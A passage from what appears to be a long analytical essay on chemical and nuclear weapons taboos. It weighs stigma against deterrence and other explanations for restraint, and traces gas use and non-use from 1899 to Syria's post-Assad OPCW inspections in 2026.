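|---|---|---|
| Disgrace abroad | Other states shun, sanction or stop trusting the violator | Yes, and usually attribution as well |
| Opposition at home | Voters, legislators or allies in government punish the leader | Yes for a secret programme; no if the plan needs public approval |
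| Refusal or leaks by officials and scientists | People the programme needs decline to work on it, or expose it | No for refusal, because insiders already know; a leak is itself a means of detection |
| Loss of budgets and training | The armed forces do not prepare for a weapon they never expect to use | No |
| Options never put to leaders | Staff leave the banned weapon off the list of choices | No |

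In the compliance condition, the channels that work through exposure make up S, the harm from disgrace. Leaks raise the chance of detection. Refusal adds to k, the burden of cheating unobserved, and neglect by the armed forces reduces the gain from cheating.

Of the ways stigma might restrain a state, fear of public reaction has the best evidence. In Tannenwald's account of the Korean War, as reported in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025), many of Eisenhower's officials believed that atomic weapons could halt the Chinese counter-offensive, but he held back because he worried about opinion at home and abroad. The political scientist Reid Pauly found that officials who took part in Cold War war games were anxious about looking like warmongers. Both findings concern the open use of a weapon, where a government could expect an immediate public reaction, whereas a secret laboratory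 would provoke one only if someone exposed it.

Whether people refuse to work on a weapons programme depends on which professions it needs. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that professions instil values along with skills. Doctors, in their example, are trained to put life above all else, while soldiers are trained to sacrifice it for strategic goals. A programme that needs doctors may therefore have more trouble recruiting than one that needs only engineers. But a leak does not prove that the person behind it acted from conscience, since the Iraqi defection arose from a family quarrel.

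Budget decisions leave better records. Price cites a post-war study of German chemical warfare to support the claim that legal restraints were at least partly responsible for the low priority Germany gave the weapon. An army with few stocks and little training has less to gain from breaking a ban, so a norm that keeps a weapon a low priority can reduce the temptation to use it, even if nobody considers morality when deciding. This protection lasts only while the weapon is neglected, and a new war or a secret service with its own money could revive a programme.

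Options that staff never put to leaders are the hardest to document, because a discussion that did not happen leaves no record. Finnemore and Sikkink make a similar point about internalised norms in general, which are both powerful and hard to see because people do not question them. The early nuclear record does include cases where presidents held back even though the option had reached them. Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using atomic weapons in Korea, and in 1961 advisers gave President Kennedy a plan for the Berlin crisis whose last phase was general nuclear war.

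E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* warns that a ban can also erode at its edges if people stop discussing it, because they forget the arguments for it and avoid awkward cases. Its main example is incapacitating chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids in war but which some states have used in law enforcement. When Russian forces used such an agent to end the Moscow theatre siege in 2002, at least 125 hostages died. A government could keep stocks for the police and insist that the taboo was intact, while coming closer each year to a military option.

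### Other reasons for restraint

A state may forgo a banned weapon for reasons unrelated to stigma. Four rival explanations recur in the literature, and each predicts something that the stigma explanation does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What stigma predicts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: the state fears retaliation | Restraint disappears against an enemy who cannot hit back | Restraint continues against weak enemies |
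| Low military value: the weapon is not worth having | Restraint ends when the weapon becomes useful | Leaders forgo the weapon even when their own officers think it would help |
| Organisational culture: the weapon does not suit how the armed forces like to fight | Services with different traditions behave differently under the same norm | Services are restrained even when the weapon suits their way of fighting |
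| Selection: states sign only what they would have done anyway | Joining changes nothing, and parties leave or cheat once their interests change | Some states give up weapons they wanted, and even non-parties feel pressure |

Deterrence is the usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls it "either wrong or incomplete", and her case rests on American decisions in which fear of retaliation was not enough to explain restraint. Defenders of deterrence reply that a nuclear state that attacks a non-nuclear one may still fear the victim's nuclear-armed patron, or fear setting a precedent that will hurt it in a later crisis. This is reasonable, but once deterrence includes fear of precedent, it can explain restraint in almost any war, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

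Goddard and Larkin suggest a sharper comparison by splitting each side of the debate. Deterrence may depend on how much damage retaliation would do or on how likely it seems. Moral restraint may come from a taboo on the weapon itself or from a norm against killing civilians, which forbids nuclear weapons only as long as they kill many. Precise, low-yield nuclear weapons make use more likely if restraint depends on the damage from a nuclear exchange or the number of dead civilians, but restraint should continue if it depends on a taboo or a credible threat of retaliation. Continued restraint would therefore not show which of those last two was responsible, and an analyst would still need to know what officials said to each other in private.

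They also think that most studies treat norms too much as limits on what governments can do. Officials also use norms to argue for what they want to do, and a government could defend a precise nuclear strike as the option that spares civilians. A strong norm against killing civilians would then help to justify breaking the nuclear taboo.

The argument from military value is much older. In 1928 M. W. Royse, an American writer on bombing, claimed that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Chemical weapons are a difficult case for this rule, and Price points out that some military writers have called the aversion to them irrational for that reason. But an army that has neglected a weapon because of its reputation will find it less useful, so stigma may be partly responsible for its low value. A historian would have to show whether the stigma or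 the low value came first.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes restraint to organisational culture in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995). Armed forces have settled ideas about how to fight and tend to neglect whatever does not fit. Price reports that Legro uses this to explain why armies were unprepared for gas warfare and did not wage it, without dismissing the prohibition altogether. The explanation overlaps with the loss of budgets and training, and the two may look alike in a given archive. They can be distinguished when a banned weapon suits a service's favourite doctrine, because culture would then favour the weapon despite the stigma against it.

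Selection is the most serious problem in judging whether treaties restrain states. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance rates often mean only that states signed agreements asking for little more than they would have done anyway. Fearon's point about the talks that states never seriously begin raises a similar suspicion. The nuclear taboo is partly exempt from this problem, because the nuclear powers never joined a treaty against use, and Washington resisted the norm for years. The problem is greater for the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention, since a long list of members with no interest in the weapon is poor evidence that either treaty restrains anyone. Better evidence would be a state that had a programme when it signed and gave it up, or one that kept to the treaty after a new threat gave it a strong reason to leave.

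These explanations can all be partly true of the same decision. Tannenwald says that the taboo reinforces deterrence and also restrains states where deterrence is absent. The useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different decisions, because the enemy could not retaliate and the generals wanted the weapon, and where there is a record of what they said to each other.

### What does a denial show?

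Governments accused of using a banned weapon usually deny it, which Price takes as a sign that the norm is strong. Both sides in Syria denied using chemical weapons, and he reads this as an admission that no one who wants to be accepted as a legitimate government can defend using them. He relies on a 1986 argument by Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie that a norm can remain valid even when a state violates it, depending on how the violator justifies itself and how others respond. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a history programme that draws on Price's work, says that Iraq's refusal to admit gas attacks during its war with Iran helped mark the weapon as aberrant. Earlier defenders of gas, by contrast, had openly claimed that it was more humane than bayonets and shells.

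On a sceptical reading, a denial is weak evidence of shame, because a government that feels none still has good reasons to deny an attack, such as avoiding sanctions, air strikes or a trial. Innocent governments deny accusations too, so a denial does not help establish who is guilty either.

Price is right about the audience, I think the evidence allows, but a denial says little about the person making it.

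A violator's denial shows that it expects others to disapprove and their disapproval to hurt. In the compliance condition, this is evidence for S and not for k. A government that feared only exposure would deny everything and carry on in secret. Denial may also make exposure less damaging, because it gives friendly states a reason to say that the facts are in dispute.

A denial is stronger evidence of stigma when the state gives something up by making it. A regime that uses gas to terrify its enemies, for example, loses part of the effect if it cannot boast about it. A state gives up more when it admits inspectors or destroys a stockpile. But Syria took those steps under threat of an American attack, so the threat may explain them as well as stigma does.

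Other kinds of excuse are also informative. In Vietnam the United States used riot-control agents and defoliants, and maintained that this was not chemical warfare. That position accepted the ban but narrowed what it covered. When the United States explained why it needed landmines in South Korea, it admitted the conduct and asked for an exception. Finnemore and Sikkink count this as evidence of a norm, since without one there would have been nothing to explain. The worst sign for a norm would be a government that used the weapon and said so proudly, without damaging its relations with other states. How others react is therefore at least as informative as what the accused says. Price contrasts the outcry over Syria with the weak response to Iraq in the 1980s, although Iraq's denials were much like Syria's.

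### Would the public object?

Researchers have tried to measure the nuclear taboo directly with survey experiments. Participants read about an imaginary crisis and say whether they would support a nuclear strike. Different groups read different versions, so researchers can see which details affect support.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran the best-known experiment in 2013, asking Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda. According to Goddard and Larkin, the three found "relatively little evidence" that moral norms constrained the public. Support depended on whether the strike would work. Later studies by Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found the same pattern in other scenarios, including a war with Iran, and among the British, French and Israeli publics. People preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal, but supported nuclear ones that seemed likely to be more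 effective. Their support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose.

These publics have some concern for civilians and a preference against nuclear weapons, but a military advantage can outweigh that preference, so it is not a taboo in the strict sense.

Other researchers dispute how firm the result is. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the 2013 experiment in 2020, with variations that tested what people knew about international law and how the wording affected them. They concluded that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrain American opinion. In further studies, support for a nuclear strike fell when people learned about its disadvantages. Because answers change this much with the information provided, they are a weak guide to public opinion in a real crisis, when opponents of a strike would also be making their case.

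The experiments are most relevant to domestic opposition. If voters would accept a nuclear strike, a president has less to fear from them than the taboo account implies. But a leader acts on what he expects voters to think, so Eisenhower could have been restrained by fear of a public anger that would never have come. The surveys also cannot test whether staff would leave a nuclear strike off the list of options, because the researchers have already included it. And they don't show how officials with years of training and responsibility for the result would choose. Pauly's war games and the archives are better sources for that. The political scientist Mark Bell argues that significant historical evidence still suggests moral considerations played a part in some decisions not to use the bomb.

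## Did the ban on gas work before there were inspectors?

Governments have had to decide whether to use gas, sometimes when they had it in stock and their generals were asking for it. States first agreed to restrict gas in 1899, but the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) brought in inspectors only in 1997, almost 100 years later (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 1997). Until then, the world learned of violations mainly from victims, reporters and rival armies.

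A gas attack on a battlefield is fairly visible, so these decades provide little evidence about cheating that nobody can detect. They provide more evidence about what happens when others can see a violation but dispute who committed it, or know who did and choose not to act.

### A ban on a weapon nobody had

In the Hague Declaration of 1899, states promised not to use projectiles whose purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, explains that delegates wanted some agreement to show for a grand peace conference, and that a weapon no army yet had was easy to give up. The promise was also narrow. It applied only in wars between parties and lapsed as soon as a state outside the declaration joined the fighting, according to the terms quoted in Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*.

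Germany released chlorine from cylinders against Allied trenches near Ypres in April 1915. It could claim that it had not broken its promise, which covered only projectiles, and it argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Britain responded with its own gas in September.

The wording still had some effect. According to *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, France and Britain at first forbade shells filled with their most lethal gases, and France lifted part of its ban only in February 1916, when it seemed in danger of losing Verdun. The head of the French chemical services claimed in 1919 that France had held these shells back until Germany broke the letter of the declaration by firing comparable ones, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Even if he was right, the law delayed one kind of attack by only some months, until France faced a major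 defeat.

Better verification would not have prevented the declaration's failure, because the soldiers at Ypres knew at once that they had been attacked with gas. The ban had a loophole and no history of restraint behind it, and the armies in the trenches badly wanted a way to break the deadlock. Most of the powers that might have punished a violator were already at war.

### A promise not to use gas first

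After the war, the American and British chemical industries and gas-warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and keep their budgets. In 1921 the *New York Times* reported, citing the US Chemical Warfare Service, that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Price and Tannenwald argue that the campaign backfired because frightened people wanted a ban more than they wanted preparations for gas warfare.

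At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised states to restrict gas only as they restricted high explosives, by forbidding its use against cities. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed a complete ban instead. He was ready to settle for less but met little resistance, partly because delegates thought they were repeating older, minor promises. The treaty never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Geneva conference had met to discuss the arms trade and decided that it had no authority to create a new rule, so it presented the Protocol as confirming an old one. Price and Tannenwald conclude that the agreements of the 1920s would have been unlikely without the Hague Declaration. No one can prove that, but the delegates repeatedly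 cited the earlier bans as their justification.

The Protocol banned the use of gas in war. Maskell (2026) points out in *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* that it did not ban developing or producing gas. Most states joined with reservations declaring that the Protocol would no longer bind them towards a state that violated it. These reservations turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first, and governments could lawfully keep stocks to retaliate.

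A promise not to use gas first needs little verification, since an army attacked with gas will usually know it. The promise also relies on that army for enforcement. A victim with no gas of its own must hope that other states will act for it, and if both sides accuse each other of using gas first, each has an excuse to continue.

The United States had pressed for the ban even though its naval advisers warned that the country "would undoubtedly give up a material advantage". This counts against the theory that states ban only useless weapons. But the Senate did not approve the Protocol, after lobbying by the chemical industry and the American Legion, a veterans' organisation. The Legion declared in 1926 that gas was among the most humane weapons of war. The United States did not join until 1975. Japan also signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1970, so the Protocol bound neither country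 during the Second World War.

### Why did the armies of the Second World War hold back?

All the main belligerents in the Second World War prepared for gas warfare. Iddon's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen* describes "vast stockpiles" in Britain and Germany, and SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971) also tabulates American and Japanese production up to 1945. The British government issued gas masks to civilians and urged people to carry them everywhere. Officers and politicians proposed using gas several times, but the Western Allies and the Axis powers never fought each other with it.

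In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed imminent, General Sir John Dill, the head of the British army, suggested using gas against troops landing on the beaches. Major General Henderson objected that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill had the preparations made anyway. The invasion never came, so nobody knows whether Britain would have broken its promise, but the government was clearly prepared to do so if national survival was at risk.

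Churchill raised the idea again in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London. In a minute to his chiefs of staff, he asked for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would help Britain and dismissed the moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against it, mainly because gas would hamper the Allied armies in France and bring retaliation on British cities. Churchill was unconvinced, but wrote that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors" at once. The decision rested mainly on the military case against gas and not at all on his own aversion, though he evidently also expected moral opposition to cause him difficulty.

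Germany had perhaps its best opportunity to use gas a month earlier, when Allied troops crowded onto the Normandy beaches. Price thinks gas could well have been decisive there, and attributes Hitler's restraint largely to fear of retaliation. A reference work from ABC-CLIO adds that Hitler's advisers were certain that Britain and the United States had similar weapons. They were partly wrong, because the Allies lacked Germany's nerve gases. With no inspectors to correct them, German officials overestimated the enemy's arsenal and became more cautious. Accurate information would have weakened deterrence in this case, which suggests that better verification does not always help to keep a ban.

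Price also mentions, only as a claim, that Hitler ordered gas attacks in the last days of the war and his generals refused. If this is true, some restraint came from officers who no longer had much reason to fear what retaliation would do to Germany, though they may have feared for themselves.

### The American decision in the Pacific

Price and Tannenwald rely heavily on the war against Japan. Japanese soldiers held out in caves and tunnels and inflicted heavy casualties on the Americans attacking them. After field tests, Brigadier General Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses", and even the most cautious evaluators of the tests concluded that it would work. The United States still did not use gas, although Price and Tannenwald say it faced no threat of retaliation.

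The last point is too strong. Japan had gas and was using it against China, an American ally whose soldiers had little protection. American use of gas in the Pacific might also have led Germany to use it in Europe. This second danger ended only when Germany surrendered in May 1945, so fear of retaliation was at its weakest for about three months.

American restraint was weakening during those months. President Roosevelt, who had strongly opposed gas and had publicly promised in 1943 not to use it first, died in April. According to *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, racist propaganda had made using gas against the Japanese more acceptable to much of the American public. In late May General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas against the last pockets of resistance and argued that it was no less humane than flamethrowers. ABC-CLIO reports that in a study for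 the invasion of Japan, planners drew up detailed gas attacks on military targets around the city of Kagoshima, although they knew that many non-combatants would probably die.

The war ended in August, before anyone had to decide whether to use gas. Price leaves open whether the United States would have used it if the island campaigns had gone on for another year or two, since Harry Truman did not seem to share Roosevelt's dislike of it. Roosevelt's aversion explains American restraint well for most of the war, because gas could not be used without his approval and his officers had evidence that it would help. But the proposals of 1945 suggest that the aversion was partly personal, and that a wish to save American soldiers' lives could compete with it. Neither side had ratified the Protocol, so treaty law cannot explain the restraint, although a ban can influence governments that have not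 joined it.

### Were the armies simply unprepared?

Much of the literature on the war gives three reasons for restraint, which Price and Tannenwald quote from a SIPRI summary: mutual threats of retaliation, governments' abhorrence of gas (backed by public opinion and the Protocol), and the unpreparedness of the armed forces. Some of the historians they cite doubt that law or morality directly affected the decisions, but trace the unpreparedness partly to legal and moral opposition in the 1920s and 1930s.

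Officers had other reasons to neglect gas. It was a burden to transport, its military value was uncertain, and it did not fit established ideas about fighting. Price and Tannenwald answer that many new weapons meet such resistance and that armies nearly always adopt them eventually. They think stigma is why gas was an exception.

Jeffrey Legro's *Which norms matter?* (1997) tests how much the rules themselves mattered by comparing the ban on gas with two other restrictions from the years between the wars, on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on the bombing of civilians. Britain and Germany had both accepted detailed submarine rules in 1936 but abandoned them soon after the war began. Their air forces later bombed each other's cities. Legro concludes that military culture is a better predictor of which restrictions survived than the strength of the rules.

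Price and Tannenwald use the same two failures to question whether deterrence explains the restraint on gas. Submarine warfare and bombing also invited terrible retaliation, so Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of it should have worked only for gas. Together, the two arguments make it hard to explain the restraint by law alone or by fear of retaliation alone.

Gas also differed from the other two in a more practical way, because masks and protective clothing reduced its effect on a prepared enemy, whereas a merchant ship had few defences against a submarine. Price and Tannenwald mention masks and clothing to show how odd the special fear of gas was, but this protection also meant that starting a gas war against an equal could be expected to bring only a brief advantage. The simple line of "no gas" that Schelling described was easier to keep because neither side expected to gain much by crossing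 it.

Lack of preparation explains the restraint in the first years of the war better than the restraint in the last years. By 1944 both sides had produced large stocks of gas, and their objections to using it had more to do with retaliation and the effect on their own operations.

### Where the promise failed

Four violations between the 1930s and the 1980s show what the Protocol could not do.

| User and target | Had the user joined the Protocol? | Could the target retaliate with gas? | Response abroad |
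|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Protests; limited sanctions over the invasion, lifted in 1936 |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | No | Little at first; an American warning in 1942 |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Yes | No | Reports stayed in dispute; no serious penalty |
| Iraq against Iran and its own Kurds, 1980s | Yes | Barely, if at all | UN findings and condemnation; no effective penalty |

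Japan's conduct is the clearest evidence for deterrence. It used gas against Chinese soldiers and civilians but, according to ABC-CLIO, took care not to use it against American or British troops. The same army fought both enemies at the same time and under the same law, so its culture and its view of the weapon cannot explain the difference. Fear of retaliation can explain it, although China also had less power to make other governments care. Roosevelt warned Japan in 1942 that the United States would retaliate in kind for further gas attacks on China, but he never carried out the threat.

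Many Europeans regarded Italy's war in Ethiopia as colonial. In July 1935, before the invasion, an Italian newspaper argued that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation, an argument that Price and Tannenwald connect with Italy's use of gas. The article shows how Italians justified treating Ethiopia differently, though it came too early to be a defence of the gas attacks. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, denounced the attacks, and some people feared that gas would become routine in any war. But the American military concluded that attacks on an unprepared enemy in a colonial war held no lessons for it.

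Britain reacted very differently to reports of gas use in Spain. In August 1936, newspapers reported that government forces in the Spanish civil war had used tear gas. The rebels said they had gas too, but refused "to break the international law which forbids its use". British diplomats investigated and warned of grave consequences if anyone used gas, even in reprisal. By contrast, reports of Japanese gas attacks in China went largely ignored, according to *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*.

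Attribution was harder in Yemen, where Egypt backed the republicans in a civil war. Iddon states as fact that Egypt used gas there, but four years after the fighting SIPRI still classed the reports as "alleged". A government that wanted good relations with Egypt could cite this uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, and no inspectors had a standing right to investigate.

During the Iran–Iraq war, the evidence of gas attacks became much stronger but did not stop them. In 1984 a team sent by the UN secretary-general confirmed the use of chemical weapons against Iranian forces. By 1986 UN investigators had named Iraq and the Security Council had condemned the attacks, but Iraq continued them. Many governments feared an Iranian victory, and Price says the Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's use of chemical weapons. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing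 thousands of civilians. Because the dead were Iraqi citizens, lawyers could dispute whether the Protocol, an agreement about wars between states, covered the attack.

Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, when it said that it supported the general rule and had acted to defend its territory. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that there were "different views on this matter", and that they were living on a civilised and peaceful continent. These excuses, like Iraq's earlier denials, did not challenge the rule, but the rule gave Iranian soldiers very little protection. The Conversation credits the outrage over Halabja with spurring the CWC, but it came too late to help those soldiers.

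None of these victims could retaliate with gas, and all had weak support abroad. In the compliance condition, that puts both L (the loss from a broken agreement) and S (the disgrace) close to zero. With the values used earlier (δ = 0.9, L = 1, S = 10 and k = 0.3), a violation that everyone sees is worth committing only if it brings a gain above 18.3. If L and S fall to zero, the threshold drops to 0.3, the same as for a violation that nobody can see.

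### How much each explanation can carry

Fear of retaliation explains most of the restraint between states that both had gas. It fits Japan's different treatment of its enemies, the German decision in 1944 and much of the advice to Churchill. It also fits who the victims were, since none of them had a serious chemical arsenal.

Deterrence does not explain why so many other weak enemies were spared gas attacks. Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish civil war, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as conflicts in which one side could have used gas without fear of an equal reply and did not. However, SIPRI's catalogue of instances and allegations, which covers the American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, has entries for most of these wars. In some of them, gas may also have had little military value. Still, large-scale use of lethal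 gas was rare even where retaliation was impossible, so something other than deterrence must be part of the reason.

Military unreadiness made early use unattractive and gave diplomats and lawyers time. It cannot by itself explain why gas was not used, because governments chose how much to spend on gas and built up stocks once war began. Leaders' personal aversion to gas mattered a great deal in Roosevelt's case and apparently not at all in Churchill's, so no treaty could depend on it.

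The legal norm's influence is the hardest to measure because most of it was indirect. The norm helped to keep gas a low priority before 1939 and set a clear limit. Officers such as Henderson could also appeal to it when a colleague proposed using gas. It was usually a secondary consideration in wartime decisions, and it protected victims abroad only when other governments had their own reasons to enforce it.

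Price and Tannenwald go further and call the taboo a necessary condition for the pattern of non-use. Testing this claim would require a comparable war between states that had gas and had never banned it, and there has been no such war. The First World War comes closest, since the ban was then weak and untried, and armies used gas on a huge scale within a year. But fear of retaliation was also weaker in 1915, when Germany had reason to think that its enemies could not respond quickly. By 1939 both the ban and the threat of retaliation had grown stronger, so comparing the two wars cannot separate their effects.

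## What have inspections changed for chemical weapons?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) closed the largest gap in the Geneva Protocol by banning the possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. Its 193 members must destroy any stocks they have and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague. Inspections now back up the older stigma against gas.

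### Declarations, visits and destruction

A state that joins the convention declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian facilities that work with certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Inspectors then check the declaration on site. They count the weapons, watch the state destroy them and confirm that it has put the weapons plants out of action.

Supervised destruction has worked well. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, credits the OPCW with overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles. These came to about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

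Inspectors also visit civilian industry, though much less thoroughly. The American Chemical Society reports that the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. They reached just over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. The 2027 budget provides for 241 industry inspections, so if there are still about 5,000 sites, inspectors would visit each one about every 20 years on average. They go more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

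The convention provides for challenge inspections when a member suspects cheating. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state at short notice, whether or not that state has declared the site. The suspected state can shield unrelated military secrets but cannot refuse the inspection, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote.

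No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, though members have often accused each other of violations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without asking for an inspection, and Cuba made a similar accusation about the American base at Guantanamo Bay. These accusations make deterrence a poor explanation for the lack of requests, although O'Neill's work on inspection games suggests that a rarely used inspection system may be deterring cheats. Governments have other reasons to hesitate. A request may reveal what their spies know, an inspection that finds nothing may seem to clear a guilty state, and the accused may ask for an inspection in return.

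In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. An inspection would have been a lawful way to test the suspicion about that site, but it could not have punished anyone for Douma.

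### What inspectors can miss

Routine inspections are based on what a state declares, so inspectors do not schedule visits to an undeclared site unless a sample, a document or a defector reveals it.

The amount of poison needed for an assassination is far too small to show up in a factory's accounts. Such an amount has no military significance, so missing it hardly matters by the standard of adequate verification, but a murder with a banned weapon can still do great political damage.

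The convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, including new agents that appear on none of its lists. But inspectors organise their routine work around those lists, which makes new agents harder to find. Routine inspection is also of limited use for chlorine, because industry uses it widely and an inspector who finds a cylinder of it has found nothing illegal.

### Syria inside the convention

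Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, about three weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Price put the death toll at about 1,400. Syria disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to the website Al-Bab (2025). The chemicals it declared left the country in 2014 for destruction abroad, and the OPCW later verified that Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities.

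Inspectors soon found that Syria's declaration was incomplete. The OPCW's 152nd monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), lists 26 problems that inspectors had raised since 2014. Only seven were resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

Chemical attacks also continued. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW worked to identify those responsible from 2015 until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave the task to their own inspectorate, which set up an Investigation and Identification Team. The team's first report, quoted in Al-Bab (2020), attributed three attacks on Ltamenah to the Syrian air force. BBC News' *Syrian air force behind 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqeb, OPCW finds* describes the second report,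 and EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, summarises the fifth.

| Attack | What the team concluded | When it named the Syrian air force |
|---|---|---|
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | A helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more | January 2026 |
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Aircraft dropped sarin on two days, and a helicopter dropped chlorine on a hospital; at least 106 people affected | April 2020 |
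| Saraqeb, 4 February 2018 | A helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder | April 2021 |

The team later blamed the air force for the Douma attack too. It has investigated only some of the alleged attacks, and there is no agreed total for the war. The OPCW has also found that the Islamic State group used chemical weapons (WTOP News, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

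Syria was penalised late. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Ltamenah report was the first in which the OPCW's secretariat formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights in the organisation. Syria continued to deny all the accusations and dismissed the Saraqeb finding as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

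The OPCW's team could not have deterred any of these attacks, because it did not yet exist. The earlier joint body did exist when aircraft attacked Kafr Zeita and Ltamenah, but the prospect that it would name the culprit did not prevent those attacks.

### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have had a role in the weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 and judged that at least four might need to be declared. They found traces of chemical warfare agents in buried barrels at one site.

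That month inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's delegation counted 54 bombs like those dropped on Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). The delegation also announced the arrest of 18 people, including senior officers. The UN's disarmament chief calls the find a "momentous discovery" in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

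The find confirms that the inspectors were right to distrust Syria's declaration. It also shows how little they could do while Assad ruled. For more than ten years they could tell that the accounts were inconsistent, but they could not find the weapons until the government changed.

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence in a way that would have looked like concealment under Assad. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders but found them gone. Syrian officials said someone had taken them to a scrapyard and destroyed them, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), and the army opened an investigation.

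In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. By October the organisation had restored Syria's rights, which Britain welcomed in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The search continues, and in early November a team found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة* from the Syrian state news agency, SANA.

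### Did Syria strengthen the taboo?

Price thought in 2013 that the Ghouta attack was, against all expectation, reinforcing the taboo. He pointed to the strong outcry, Syria's decision to join the convention, and the fact that no other state seemed eager to copy its use of gas. He added that the use of gas had moved countries to meaningful action, whereas about 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons had not.

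Bentley (2016) disagrees, arguing in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* that political actors used the taboo to pursue their own policies and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. Bentley also criticises the "false hierarchies" that set chemical weapons apart from other ways of killing.

The chlorine attacks count against Price's more hopeful expectations. Syria went on using chemical weapons for years after joining the convention under intense pressure. At least in the attacks that the OPCW's team has attributed, the government mostly used chlorine, which is usually less deadly than sarin, and that could reflect some lingering restraint. But Syria had also surrendered much of its sarin programme, and chlorine was easier to explain away and less likely to bring air strikes. Those reasons could explain the choice even if Assad felt no aversion to gas, and he used sarin again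 in 2017.

Price's claim held up better for other governments, which kept condemning the attacks and created new mechanisms to investigate them. According to E-International Relations, the claim still went too far, because the threatened strikes never came after Ghouta, the Security Council could not agree on how to establish who was responsible, and other armed groups had learned from later attacks how useful chemicals could be for spreading terror.

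Bentley's first claim is compatible with Price's, since a politician can exploit a taboo only if other people hold it. Her claim that the taboo made matters worse is harder to establish. One argument for it is that the 2013 deal removed declared chemicals but left Assad free to use other weapons in a war that had killed at least 380,000 people by the time of the Saraqeb report. Price answers that no country was considering intervention before the chemical attacks, so attention to gas did not prevent an intervention that would otherwise have happened. The political scientist Charli Carpenter replied that the reaction to gas might have made conventional atrocities easier to commit, but agreed that this needed evidence. The length and severity of the war after the deal are not sufficient evidence, because the war might have been just as long and severe without the deal.

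### Salisbury and Navalny

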